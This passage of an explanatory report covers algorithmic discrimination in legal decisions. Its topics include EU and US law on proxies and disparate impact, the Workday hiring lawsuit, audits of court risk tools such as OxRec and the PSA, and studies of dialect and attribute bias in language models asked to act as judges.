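Wachter and colleagues also think that bias-preserving measures create a legal risk. A claimant can point to a known history of inequality in, say, hiring, and argue that a model built to match past decisions will continue it. If the court accepts this as initial evidence of discrimination, the company must show that the model is necessary and proportionate. The model is necessary only if no less harmful method would achieve the same aim. Wachter and colleagues argue that a "bias transforming" measure, which a model that perfectly reproduced past decisions would not automatically satisfy, may be a less harmful method.

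A company could dispute the last step by arguing that the alternative would predict less well and so would not achieve the same aim. The claimant would also need a reason to believe that this model, and not just the industry, had inherited the inequality. But the argument is strong when the labels are past human decisions, as they are for a program that predicts court rulings. It is much weaker when the label is an independently established fact, such as a biopsy result, and Wachter and colleagues make an exception for that case.

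### What can a developer still do?

European developers can still test their systems for discrimination. Wachter and colleagues allow any fairness measure for diagnosis and advise testing with as many as possible. For systems that make decisions about people in areas with a history of unjustified inequality, they recommend choosing a bias-transforming measure or writing down in advance why a bias-preserving one is justified. Intent is irrelevant under EU law, so a company that never tested its model cannot defend itself by saying it did not know the model discriminated.

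Testing can also lead to a better model. If a hiring program penalises career breaks, the developer can check whether breaks predict poor work, and reduce their weight if they do not. The capacity-and-use test can also warn the developer about features at this stage. A feature such as "wife" needs immediate attention, because no business reason is likely to excuse its use, whereas for postcode the developer needs evidence that using it serves a legitimate aim and that nothing less harmful would do. Both checks need data about protected characteristics, and the law restricts collecting it.

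### Groups that no list protects

Even a model that passes every test may treat some people badly for reasons the law does not cover. The EU's equality directives protect a closed list of characteristics: sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. But a program can sort people into groups that nobody had thought of. For example, a lender might refuse everyone who applies after midnight, uses an old phone and has moved house twice in a year, because its model finds that such people often default.

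The members of this group do not know that it exists. If most of them belong to one ethnic minority, they may have a claim of indirect discrimination. But if the group cuts across every characteristic listed in the directives, it resembles a disadvantaged minority only in that the lender treats its members worse, and the directives give them no claim, however arbitrary the refusal.

An open list of protected grounds can cover groups that an algorithm invents. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids discrimination on grounds "such as" race and sex, and its list ends with "other status". It is also more relevant to bail and sentencing, which the directives do not cover. But every statistical model sorts people into groups, and a law that treated each of them like a racial group would forbid prediction. The European Court of Human Rights therefore demands much weightier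 reasons for distinctions based on race or sex than for most others. People in an invented group can ask for a reason for their treatment, but a modest one may be enough.

### Proxies in American law

In *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976), the US Supreme Court took the opposite view from the CJEU in *Dekker*, holding that an employer's disability plan could exclude pregnancy without discriminating by sex under Title VII. Congress reversed that result in 1978 by amending the statute to cover pregnancy. American courts have no general doctrine of inextricable links under which they could treat other proxies the same way.

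According to Weerts and colleagues, most scholars have assumed that an American developer avoids disparate treatment by leaving out protected characteristics, as long as nobody chose the other features in order to harm a group. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that knowing about the harm is not enough to prove discriminatory purpose. Officials must have acted "because of" an adverse effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A model-fitting program that gives weight to postcode because this lowers the error has no such purpose.

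Wachter and colleagues suggest, however, that if a company tests a model, discovers a disparity and does nothing, a court could treat its inaction as evidence of intent to discriminate. This gives American companies a reason not to test their models, or to keep the results confidential.

Prince and Schwarcz's definition of proxy discrimination covers only some disparate impact cases, because it excludes features that merely happen to correlate with a protected characteristic. The definition does not by itself create a legal rule. The developer and the claimant may both be unaware of why a feature predicts an outcome, and a company can answer a disparate impact claim by showing that the feature is predictive.

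Fagan, a legal scholar, considers three possible rules: no proxies, least proxy power and capped proxy power. These rules can lead to different results for the same tool. In this invented example, the two groups are equal in size, so a guess that is right half the time is no better than chance.

| Version of the tool | Correct predictions | Correct guesses of group from the features used |
|---|---|---|
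| 1 | 70% | 80% |
| 2 | 70% | 65% |
| 3 | 66% | 50% |

A ban on proxies would permit only version 3. A rule of least proxy power would select version 2 if it applied only to versions that predict equally well. A cap of 70% would permit versions 2 and 3 and let the developer choose between them.

The outright ban is the simplest rule but would forbid nearly every useful feature. The least-power rule resembles the last stage of a disparate impact claim, in which the claimant identifies a less harmful alternative. It reduces accuracy only slightly, but it would allow a very strong proxy if no weaker one were equally accurate. A cap avoids that result, but somebody has to choose the number, and the same feature may be under the cap in one state and over it in another.

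The law on proxies also restricts people who want to help a disadvantaged group. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life, but the Court warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman has examined the resulting proxy problem of when a neutral criterion counts as the use of race.

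If the law ignored a university's reasons for preferring applicants from poor neighbourhoods, the university could restore a forbidden racial preference by choosing the right postcodes. But if the law treated every criterion that correlates with race as suspect, the university could hardly select anyone. A rule based on purpose avoids both problems, but it makes the same postcode preference lawful for one university and unlawful for another. The middle-school case that the Supreme Court agreed to hear in October 2026 may settle whether challengers must prove disproportionate harm as well as purpose.

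### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Unintended proxies fall mostly under disparate impact, so their legal status depends heavily on whether anyone enforces that doctrine. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed all federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact liability, according to Jenner's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?* On 15 September 2025, the EEOC told its investigators to close all pending disparate-impact charges, the law firm Dorsey (2025) reported.

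After the Department of Justice repealed its Title VI rule in December 2025, other departments did the same. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations on 11 June 2026, citing the executive order and the Justice Department's change. The Department of Labor's repeal took effect on 2 July, according to the National Law Review's *Title VI Shift* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services followed on 24 July without inviting public comment, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports.

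The retreat from disparate-impact liability goes beyond federal funding. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing from its credit rules the language that supports disparate-impact claims, according to Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement*. In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases, arguing that they exceeded its authority and pushed companies into decisions based on race, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports. The EEOC has since revoked its guidance on how employers may use arrest and conviction records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*.

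The Title VI repeals matter most for courts and probation services, because many of them receive federal money. Since the Supreme Court's 2001 ruling, private individuals had been unable to sue over discriminatory effects under the Title VI regulations, so enforcement depended on federal agencies. Now that the Justice Department has repealed its rules on such effects, a defendant who objects to a racial disparity in a risk tool generally needs evidence of intent or a state law that supports the claim.

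Employment is different because the disparate-impact doctrine is in the statute. Title VII still requires an employer to show that a practice with a disparate impact is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Workers can sue without the EEOC's support. Jenner adds that unequal effects remain useful as evidence in cases about intentional discrimination.

The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion would sharply narrow the statutory disparate impact claim. According to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), the department's lawyers would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job. The worker would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and then identify an alternative that served the employer equally well. Almost any hiring model with some predictive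 value would pass this test. The opinion guides the executive branch, but judges do not have to follow it.

In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Massachusetts, rejected the federal position in their joint *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They call disparate-impact liability a longstanding and constitutional tool, and say that neither the President nor an agency can rewrite a law that Congress passed. The guidance creates no new rights or duties, but it tells companies that they may still face claims under state law for practices that federal agencies no longer pursue.

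### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most prominent American test of these rules for a predictive model is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and received no offers. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

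Mobley's CV includes a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. A program with no columns for race, sex or age could infer all three from that line. Mobley also alleges that some employers required personality tests that people with depression tend to do worse on. The court has not decided whether Workday's software used any of this information against him.

Workday argued that the employment statutes did not apply to it because it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin disagreed in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024). The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that companies delegated part of their hiring to Workday's tools. She allowed his disparate impact claims to continue but dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, because he had not adequately alleged that Workday intended employers to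 use its tools in a discriminatory way. His case therefore relies on disparate impact, a kind of claim that federal agencies have stopped bringing.

In a ruling of 22 June 2026, Lin extended the case to California's employment law. Workday had objected that some applicants and jobs were in other states, but she held that the claims could proceed because the company allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this law a vendor is liable for its own conduct, and the claimant does not first have to prove that the employer broke the law.

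The same ruling let a claim about proxies for disability proceed. One plaintiff alleges that the tools can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) describes this as a refusal to dismiss a claim about "proxy indicators". But according to Maatman and colleagues, Lin decided only that an earlier order had given the plaintiff permission to add the allegation. She did not rule that a gap in someone's work history is a proxy for disability, or that using it would be unlawful.

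Workday replies that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". That would be a strong answer to a claim of explicit classification, but it does not answer a claim about proxies, because a qualification can reveal a trait. The plaintiffs have to show what the tools did with such information. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused the plaintiffs Workday's own bias-testing data because the company's lawyers had curated it.

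The plaintiffs also want to sue on behalf of a much larger group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and refuse to certify the wider classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments, which are mostly about proof. Workday says there is no evidence that its tools scored most of these people, and that the plaintiffs' expert offered no opinion on causation. It adds that applicants reported rejection or silence from both the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

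That last comparison proves little by itself, because most job applications are rejected at any employer. A better test would compare rejection rates for similar applicants with and without the feature. But the objection is right that the plaintiffs' evidence has a gap, because they need to show that the software used a proxy, not only that it could have. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

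Whatever she decides, the case concerns employment, not courts. Workday may be liable because Title VII and similar statutes cover an employer's agents and prohibit some discriminatory effects even when they are unintended. Because these statutes govern employment, they do not help a defendant whom a judge detains based on a risk score, either against the court or against the company that sold it the tool.

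## What has been found in court records and in risk tools used by courts?

A defendant who suspects that a risk score is unfair can rarely get the evidence to prove it, so most of what is known about these tools comes from researchers and official inspectors. Some study the past decisions that a model would learn from, and others study the tools that courts and probation services already use.

### A "typical" judge and a "fair" judge

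Sargent and Weber (2021), in *Identifying biases in legal data*, looked for disparities in records of narcotics and theft cases published by the State's Attorney of Cook County, Illinois. They examined two decisions: whether the defendant got a bond without having to pay, and whether a plea bargain brought a reduced charge. Each combination of crime and decision had between 12,000 and 35,000 cases.

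They first trained an ordinary model to reproduce the decisions and called it the "typical" judge. They then trained "fair" judges on the same cases, each with an added constraint such as demographic parity or equalised odds. The models used seven features, including the defendant's age, the class of the charge, the judge and the police agency, but not race or sex. The typical judge still treated demographic groups differently. These are the gaps between groups, in percentage points, when the simplest type of model predicted charge reductions in narcotics cases.

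| Model | Predicted reductions | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge | 6.8 | 1.4 | 12.0 |
| Fair judge (demographic parity) | 0.2 | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| Fair judge (equalised odds) | 0.5 | 6.8 | 5.1 |

Demographic parity nearly removed the gap in predicted reductions, but it created a new gap among defendants who had actually received a reduction. Even the equalised odds constraint, which is meant to close that gap, widened it on the test cases.

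The recorded decisions differed less by race than the model's predictions did. Across both crimes, 48% of Black men and 51% of white men had their charge reduced, as did 49% of Black women and 52% of white women. A model can exaggerate a small difference when it turns probabilities into yes-or-no answers. If every white defendant had a 51% chance of a reduction and every Black defendant had a 48% chance, a model that always picked the more likely outcome would predict a reduction for every white defendant and no Black defendant.

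The results are also sensitive to small changes in the training data. Sargent and Weber repeated the training with equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable outcomes. In theft cases, charge reductions were already split 51% to 49%, so this meant discarding less than 2% of the cases, yet the gap in predicted reductions fell from 12.1 points to 4.1. The gap is therefore a poor guide to how biased the decisions were. The seven features also leave out previous convictions, which could explain part of any gap. Sargent and Weber did not check how accurately either kind of judge predicted decisions, and they offer the method as a way to notice patterns in legal data, not as a model of how courts decide.

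### One model for each group

In *Equality before the Law*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) grouped cases from a collection of 2.6 million Chinese criminal cases by region (seven provinces or their equivalents) and, separately, by the defendant's sex. They trained a separate model on each group's cases to predict the prison term from a description of the facts, then measured how much the models disagreed about the same case.

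To compare crimes with different sentences, Wang and colleagues measured how many standard deviations each prediction was above or below the average sentence for that crime. The standard deviation is the typical distance of a sentence from the average. Suppose theft sentences average 12 months with a standard deviation of 10 months. For one theft, the model trained on men's cases predicts 12 months and the model trained on women's cases predicts 8. These predictions become 0 and −0.4, and the standard deviation of those two numbers is 0.2. The inconsistency coefficient is the average of this figure over all test cases, and it is zero if the models always agree.

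| Crime | Seven regions | Seven random parts of one region | Two sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 0.376 | 0.262 | 0.220 |
| Fraud | 0.457 | 0.371 | 0.216 |
| Drug trafficking | 0.487 | 0.304 | 0.182 |
| Traffic offence | 0.553 | 0.127 | 0.251 |
| Picking quarrels and provoking trouble | 0.698 | 0.145 | 0.351 |

The middle column is a check on the method. Wang and colleagues split one region's cases at random, so any disagreement among the seven models came from the models' own errors. For traffic offences, the random split produced little disagreement, which suggests that courts in different regions do sentence differently. For theft, it produced about 70% as much disagreement as the regional split.

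Wang and colleagues conclude that sex matters much less than region. Their comparison overstates the difference, because the formula gives lower figures for two models than for seven. If predictions scattered at random by the same amount, the figure for two models would be about a third lower. After allowing for this, the figure for sex is still lower than the figure for region for all nine crimes they studied, but only barely for theft, at 0.22 against about 0.24. They also give no random-split figure for the comparison between the sexes, so some of the disagreement between those two models may be model error too.

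The coefficient has no direction, so it would be the same whether courts gave women longer or shorter sentences than men. It can point to crimes and regions that deserve a closer look, but an investigator would then have to read the cases.

### Which judge hears the case?

Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025), in *When Fairness Isn't Statistical*, applied three common machine-learning methods to more than 59,000 Canadian refugee decisions. According to the French law professor Guillaume Zambrano's summary in *The Judge Variable* (2025), asylum grant rates varied greatly with the judge, the date and the location of the court. Such details were also more useful for training models to predict the decisions than the legal substance, including the claimant's credibility and the persecution she feared.

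They then selected six judges with extreme records, three who granted asylum unusually often and three who rarely or never did. On this subset, the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed grants and false predictions of a grant, rose from 89.8% to 93.8%. According to Zambrano, the strict judges heard a disproportionate share of claims from vulnerable people. Outcomes were 20% better for minors and 54% better for LGBTQIA+ claimants when the generous judges heard their claims.

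The evidence is too weak to support Zambrano's conclusion that the result depends less on the merits of a claim than on which judge happens to hear it. Barale and colleagues picked the six judges for their extreme records, so the judges were certain to differ widely and to be easier for the model to predict. If vulnerable claimants were not assigned at random, the strict and generous judges may also have heard claims of different strength. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) sets up a more direct comparison for American asylum cases by estimating each applicant's chance of asylum under the assigned judge and under an alternate.

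Other records also suggest that the judge affects the outcome. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) attributes 59% of the variability in American asylum decisions to partisanship. Zambrano's study covers 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where children should live after their parents separate. He trained a separate model on the rulings of each of 13 judges and a general model on the rulings of all the others. The best single-judge models reached an F1 score of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the general model, which was trained on at least 14 times as many rulings.

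Some of the single-judge models were tested on only about 60 rulings each, so the best scores may be partly due to luck. A language model extracted the facts from the judgments, and Zambrano checked only the outcomes against human annotation. Profiling judges by name is a crime in France, so he replaced each name with a word from the dictionary.

### What would a model learn from these records?

Suppose 100 asylum seekers come from Country A and 100 from Country B, with equally strong claims. A lenient judge grants 70% of claims and a strict judge grants 20%. The lenient judge hears 80 of the claimants from A but only 20 from B, and the strict judge hears the rest. As a result, 60 people from A and 30 from B receive asylum.

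A model that receives each claimant's nationality but not the judge's name will learn that claims from B are 30 points less likely to succeed. This is omitted-variable bias, as in the hardship example, because the model predicts a lower chance of success for one nationality when the cause is one judge's strictness. If nationality is missing too, the model may use the claimant's language or the name of a persecuting organisation as a proxy for it.

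Adding the judge's name to the model reduces the weight on nationality to zero. A lawyer estimating her client's chances needs the name, because those chances depend on the judge. But the model would be a bad guide for a court deciding what the ruling should be, because including the name would bring a strict judge's habit into the advice.

The French custody records raise a similar problem with sex, because 67% of the rulings placed the child with the mother. A model that predicted "mother" for every case would be right two times out of three, whether or not the judges favoured women. Determining whether they did would require knowing what each parent asked for and could offer the child.

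### Error rates across groups

Risk tools usually learn from rearrests or missed court dates, not from rulings. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on such tools, most of it American. Desmarais and colleagues, whom they cite, systematically reviewed 11 studies and found that pretrial tools generally predicted about equally well for different racial groups, although three studies reported worse predictions for defendants of colour.

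However, the studies mostly compared predictive value. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that comparing false positive and true positive rates might have led to a different conclusion, as it did for COMPAS. The tools do not use race, but they typically use age, which correlates with race in American criminal data because Black defendants tend to be younger.

Leaving sex out of a risk tool can harm women, much as leaving out race harmed Black borrowers in the credit-score example. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research by Skeem and colleagues showing that a tool that ignores sex may overestimate women's risk. Suppose 80 men and 20 women have the same criminal record, and 40% of the men and 20% of the women will reoffend. That makes 32 men and 4 women, or 36% of the group. A tool without data on sex gives everyone a score of 36%, which is slightly too low for the men and far too high for the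 women. The error is larger for women because most people in the data are men.

### OxRec in Dutch probation

The most detailed recent inspection of a deployed tool is of OxRec, a risk tool used in the Netherlands. Dutch probation officers advise courts and prosecutors about suspects and offenders, and since 2018 have used OxRec to estimate the chance that someone will reoffend within two years. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security examined the tool between January and October 2025 and published its findings in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026).

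The inspectorate identified two features that could lead to discrimination against people with a migration background: the person's income and a score for their neighbourhood. According to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the constitution and international treaties forbid using such features unless the organisation takes additional safeguards. The probation service had taken no such safeguards. The law professor Gijs van Dijck had warned in 2020 that OxRec might lead to ethnic profiling, but the service judged that there was no discrimination without measuring whether there was any.

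OxRec's developers originally included migration background as a feature. They fitted the model to Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, of whom 30.75% had a migration background. For the Dutch version, they gave everyone 30.75% of the feature's weight. If the weight had been 0.40, every person would have received 0.123, regardless of origin. For severe mental illness, the tool instead assumes that nobody has it, so people who do receive scores that are too low.

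The inspectorate objects that filling in an average produces errors for individuals, and says developers should remove a feature by refitting the whole model. This is sound advice for improving accuracy, but a refitted OxRec could also discriminate more, unless its developers test for this. The current weights for neighbourhood and income come from a model that also included migration background, so they probably capture less of its effect. If developers refit the model without migration background, these two proxies could gain weight, as postcode did in the hardship example.

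The inspectorate also found programming mistakes. The software had swapped the formulas for people who had been in prison and people who had not, and it used the wrong weight for drug problems. Together with the faults in method, these mistakes put people in the wrong risk category for general reoffending in about 21% of the inspectorate's simulated cases. The category was too low in 14% of cases and too high in 7%. The simulation used the possible combinations of answers rather than real files, so the share among real defendants may differ.

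Even without the mistakes, OxRec was a poor fit for the people it scored. Eleven of its 13 features had different definitions in the Netherlands than in the original study. Voluntary work and childcare, for example, counted as having a job. On a common measure of accuracy, OxRec scored 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands. This measure is the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen person who does not reoffend, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

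The report establishes that the probation service used likely proxies without checking their effect. It gives no estimate of how much these proxies raised the scores of people with a migration background. The inspectorate did not examine how OxRec affected the advice or the sentences, but it found signs that staff might defer to the tool. In an internal podcast, the service told employees that their judgment without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin.

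After the inspectorate shared its first findings in July 2025, the probation service began correcting the OxRec software and preparing the privacy assessments that data protection law requires. The inspectorate recommended suspending OxRec if the service could not quickly repair it. The service has since paused the tool and plans to resume using it after making the improvements.

### A randomised trial of a risk score

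Court records and inspections of a tool can't show what judges would have done without its score, so researchers need some judges to see the score and others not to. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, report early results from what they believe is the first such field trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores people at their first hearing for the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses criminal history and age, but not race or sex.

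The clerk's office calculated the scores for every case and gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge also received a recommendation, either to release the person on a signature bond, which requires only a written promise to return, or to require cash bail. The early data cover 1,891 people from the first year of the trial.

The judge gave a signature bond to 705 of the 943 people whose scores were hidden and to 705 of the 948 whose scores the judge saw. The results by sex and race, calculated from the published counts, are less uniform.

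| | Signature bond, score hidden | Signature bond, score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 79% | 84% |
| Men | 74% | 72% |
| Non-white people | 73% | 74% |
| White people | 77% | 75% |

The gap between women and men grew from 5 points to 12. In their fuller analysis, Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. The PSA does not use sex, so any such effect arose from how the judge used the PSA. They found no substantial effect on racial differences. But only 400 of the people were women, and the changes in the table could be due to chance.

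### Did the score improve decisions?

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used the same trial to test whether judges who saw the score made fewer mistakes. They counted it as a mistake to give a signature bond to someone who then offended, or to require cash bail from someone who would not have offended on a signature bond. The second kind of mistake can't be observed in any single case, because nobody sees what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. This is known as the selective labels problem.

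Random assignment makes it possible to compare the two groups anyway. Let h be the share of people who would not offend on a signature bond. Because the case number decided who was in which group, h is the same in both, apart from chance. In each group:

wrong cash bail = h − share who got a signature bond and did not offend

Subtracting one group's figure from the other's cancels out h. This gives the difference between the groups, even though the total number of mistakes in each group remains unknown.

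In the early counts for new crimes, for example, 22.4% of people whose scores were hidden from the judge got a signature bond and committed a new crime, and 52.4% got one and did not. When the judge saw the score, the figures were 21.3% and 53.1%. Wrong signature bonds therefore fell by 1.1 points and wrong cash bail by 0.7 points, so the judge made about 1.7 fewer mistakes per 100 cases (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). For missed court dates, the same calculation gives 0.8 more mistakes per 100 cases. With fewer than 1,000 people in each group, differences this small could easily be due to chance. In their own analysis of slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

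One reason is that the score changed few decisions. The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 70% of cases without the score and 75% with it. The recommendations were also harsher than the judge's own decisions. Without the score, the judge required cash bail from 25% of people, while following the PSA's recommendations would have meant requiring it from 36%.

Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that automatically following the PSA would have produced more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime, particularly false positives, than leaving the decision to the judge. They reached a similar conclusion about replacing the judge with a language model. The trial tested one simple scoring tool in one county, so it does not show how a better tool would perform. Imai and colleagues add that whether the PSA's recommendations are too severe depends on how harmful a community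 considers a new crime to be.

### Are human judges fairer?

Evidence that a tool treats groups unequally is a reason to reject it only if the alternative is better. Human judges disagree with one another, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review experiments in which some judges were harsher towards people outside their own racial or ethnic group. Judges may also rely on a few prominent facts. In two English courts, a rule that used very few factors described bail decisions well, although judges say they weigh many.

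The best-known evidence in favour of algorithms is a 2018 study by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and others, which compared real bail decisions with those a machine-learning model would have made. The jurisdiction told judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest and assigned cases at random, which helped the researchers estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. In their simulation, the model could reduce crime, which here mostly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. It could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities in detention.

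The simulated model improved on judges mainly by being consistent. Stricter judges detained additional defendants from across the range of risk, not just the next riskiest. Judges also tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A model can weight the current charge according to how well it predicts risk.

This case for algorithms assumes the court follows the model and the label is reliable. A missed court date is a better label than an arrest because it depends less on where police patrol. But the result applies to a model researchers built for the purpose. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one parole or court system, in Pennsylvania, that used advanced machine learning for risk assessment. Most courts use simple points systems such as the PSA, and in Dane County the PSA did worse than the judge.

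Judges who see a risk score can still choose to ignore it. Stevenson and Doleac studied a tool that Virginia introduced to divert low-risk offenders from prison. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, judges who departed from its advice tended to give Black offenders longer sentences, so their discretion may have added a disparity absent from the tool's advice. The tool's influence on judges also declined over time, contrary to the common fear that they would come to rely on it too much.

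Some judges have good reasons to override a tool. Angelova and colleagues examined 62 judges and found that a minority made better predictions than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release people when the case file described violence or other aggravating circumstances, some of which the algorithm could not see. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which was not especially useful for predicting misconduct.

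## What happens when language models judge from the case file?

A developer can delete the column for sex or ethnicity from a risk tool's table, but a language model reads a case file, where such information is spread through the text. To hide a defendant's sex, a clerk would have to change the name and every "he" or "she", then find and remove details such as a pregnancy or a stay in a men's prison. Ethnicity is even harder to hide, because the defendant's address, job, school and way of speaking can all reveal it.

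Officials' wording also carries information about groups, as the "furtive movements" box on New York's stop forms did. A police report or judgment can contain many such phrases, and nobody has listed them.

A language model also contains associations from its general training. The bail model could link East to missed trial dates only through the ten cases in its table, but a language model may already link certain names or neighbourhoods to crime because of the news stories and online arguments in its training text. A court would not find these associations by checking its own records for bias.

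### Names and dialect

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models treat people differently because of dialect when nobody mentions race. The researchers gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English and in standard American English, and asked what the speaker was like. One pair of texts began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". When they asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its top words included "passionate" and "intelligent", but its top words for speakers of the dialect included "suspicious" and "aggressive".

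In hypothetical trials, the models were more likely to convict speakers of the dialect. They also chose the death penalty for first-degree murder more often when the defendant's statement was in the dialect. Developers had trained some of the models on people's ratings of their answers. This training made the models' open statements about African Americans more positive but left the prejudice against the dialect in place.

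Those models are now old, but *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) found a similar pattern in 19 newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered non-legal yes-or-no questions about people based on short texts. They called someone hireable 3 percentage points more often when the text contained a Black name instead of a white one, but about 30 points less often when the same content was in African American English instead of standard English.

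Auditors who only swapped names would have concluded that these models slightly favoured Black applicants. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias auditors can most easily see. That is plausible, although the study did not examine how developers trained the models. The dialect texts were also based on a list of grammatical features, so they may contain more of those features than ordinary speech does.

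Models may also change the dialect in what they write. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models preferred standard English continuations even when the preceding text was in African American English. A court that used a model to summarise a witness's statement would need to check the summary against the witness's words.

### Changing one fact at a time

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran a more systematic test on a legal task. They started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and 65 attributes ("labels") that should not affect the sentence.

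| Kind of attribute | Examples |
|---|---|
| People involved in the crime | The defendant's sex, ethnicity or wealth; the victim's age |
| Circumstances of the crime | Season, time of day, town or countryside |
| People in court | The religion or sex of the judge, prosecutor or defence lawyer |
| Procedure | Level of the court; whether the trial was broadcast online |

The attributes have 161 possible values between them. The JudiFair dataset contains one altered copy of each judgment's case facts for each value, 177,100 copies in all.

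To change a defendant's sex, for example, the researchers replace the sentence that states it with "Defendant is male", "Defendant is female" or "Defendant is non-binary". If judgments do not normally mention an attribute, the researchers add a sentence about it. The rest of the file stays the same. They send each copy to the model as a separate query, so the model cannot compare versions. In the prompt, they tell the model to act as a judge who knows Chinese law, to assume that any mitigating factor not mentioned in the file does not exist, and to give the sentence in months.

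Hu and colleagues excluded cases in which an attribute is legally relevant to the crime, such as a public official's occupation in a bribery trial.

They then calculated three measures. One of these, inconsistency, is the share of judgments in which changing an attribute changes the model's answer. If changing "male" to "female" in 100 judgments lengthens nine sentences and shortens nine others by the same proportion, inconsistency is 18%, but women are no better or worse off on average. If all 18 sentences became shorter, inconsistency would still be 18%, but the model would be biased in favour of women.

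To measure bias, they fitted this equation:

ln(sentence + 1) = constant for the judgment + effect of the altered fact + error

Each judgment has its own constant, so the equation compares only copies of the same case. The logarithm, ln, makes the effect roughly proportional, so an effect of −0.05 for women would mean that their sentences were about 5% shorter.

A model shows imbalanced inaccuracy if its errors are larger for one group. The test uses the same kind of equation, but the outcome is how far the model's sentence is from the real one. Hu and colleagues give the example of a man and a woman who each received 150 months. If the model gives the man 100 months and the woman 200, it is biased, but its inaccuracy is not imbalanced because both sentences are off by 50 months.

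One value of each attribute serves as the reference, which leaves 96 comparisons for each model. Even if no altered fact had a real effect, about five of the 96 would be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the comparisons were independent, ten or more would be significant only about 2% of the time. The researchers therefore tested whether there were too many significant effects to be due to chance. However, the comparisons are not fully independent. For example, "homosexual" and "bisexual" defendants are both compared with the same "heterosexual" copies, so an odd result in those copies can count twice.

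### What did the altered facts change?

Hu and colleagues tested 16 models, 15 of them at temperature 0, which minimizes randomness in word choice. At that setting, average inconsistency was over 15%. Fourteen of the 15 models had a larger number of significant biases than chance would explain, and 14 also had significant imbalanced inaccuracy.

Demographic attributes produced more bias than the other attributes. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, and the victim's age had one in only one model. When the defendant's sex mattered, women generally received shorter sentences, and defendants whose official residence was elsewhere tended to receive longer ones. Both patterns resemble findings about human courts. But attributes that Chinese judgments seldom record, such as sexual orientation, also appeared to matter, which suggests that some of the bias came from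 text other than court judgments.

The level of the court and restrictions on the defendant's freedom before trial were among the attributes with the most bias. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model may have learned to link those courts with longer sentences. The court's level would then be a proxy for the seriousness of the crime, even though the file already describes the crime.

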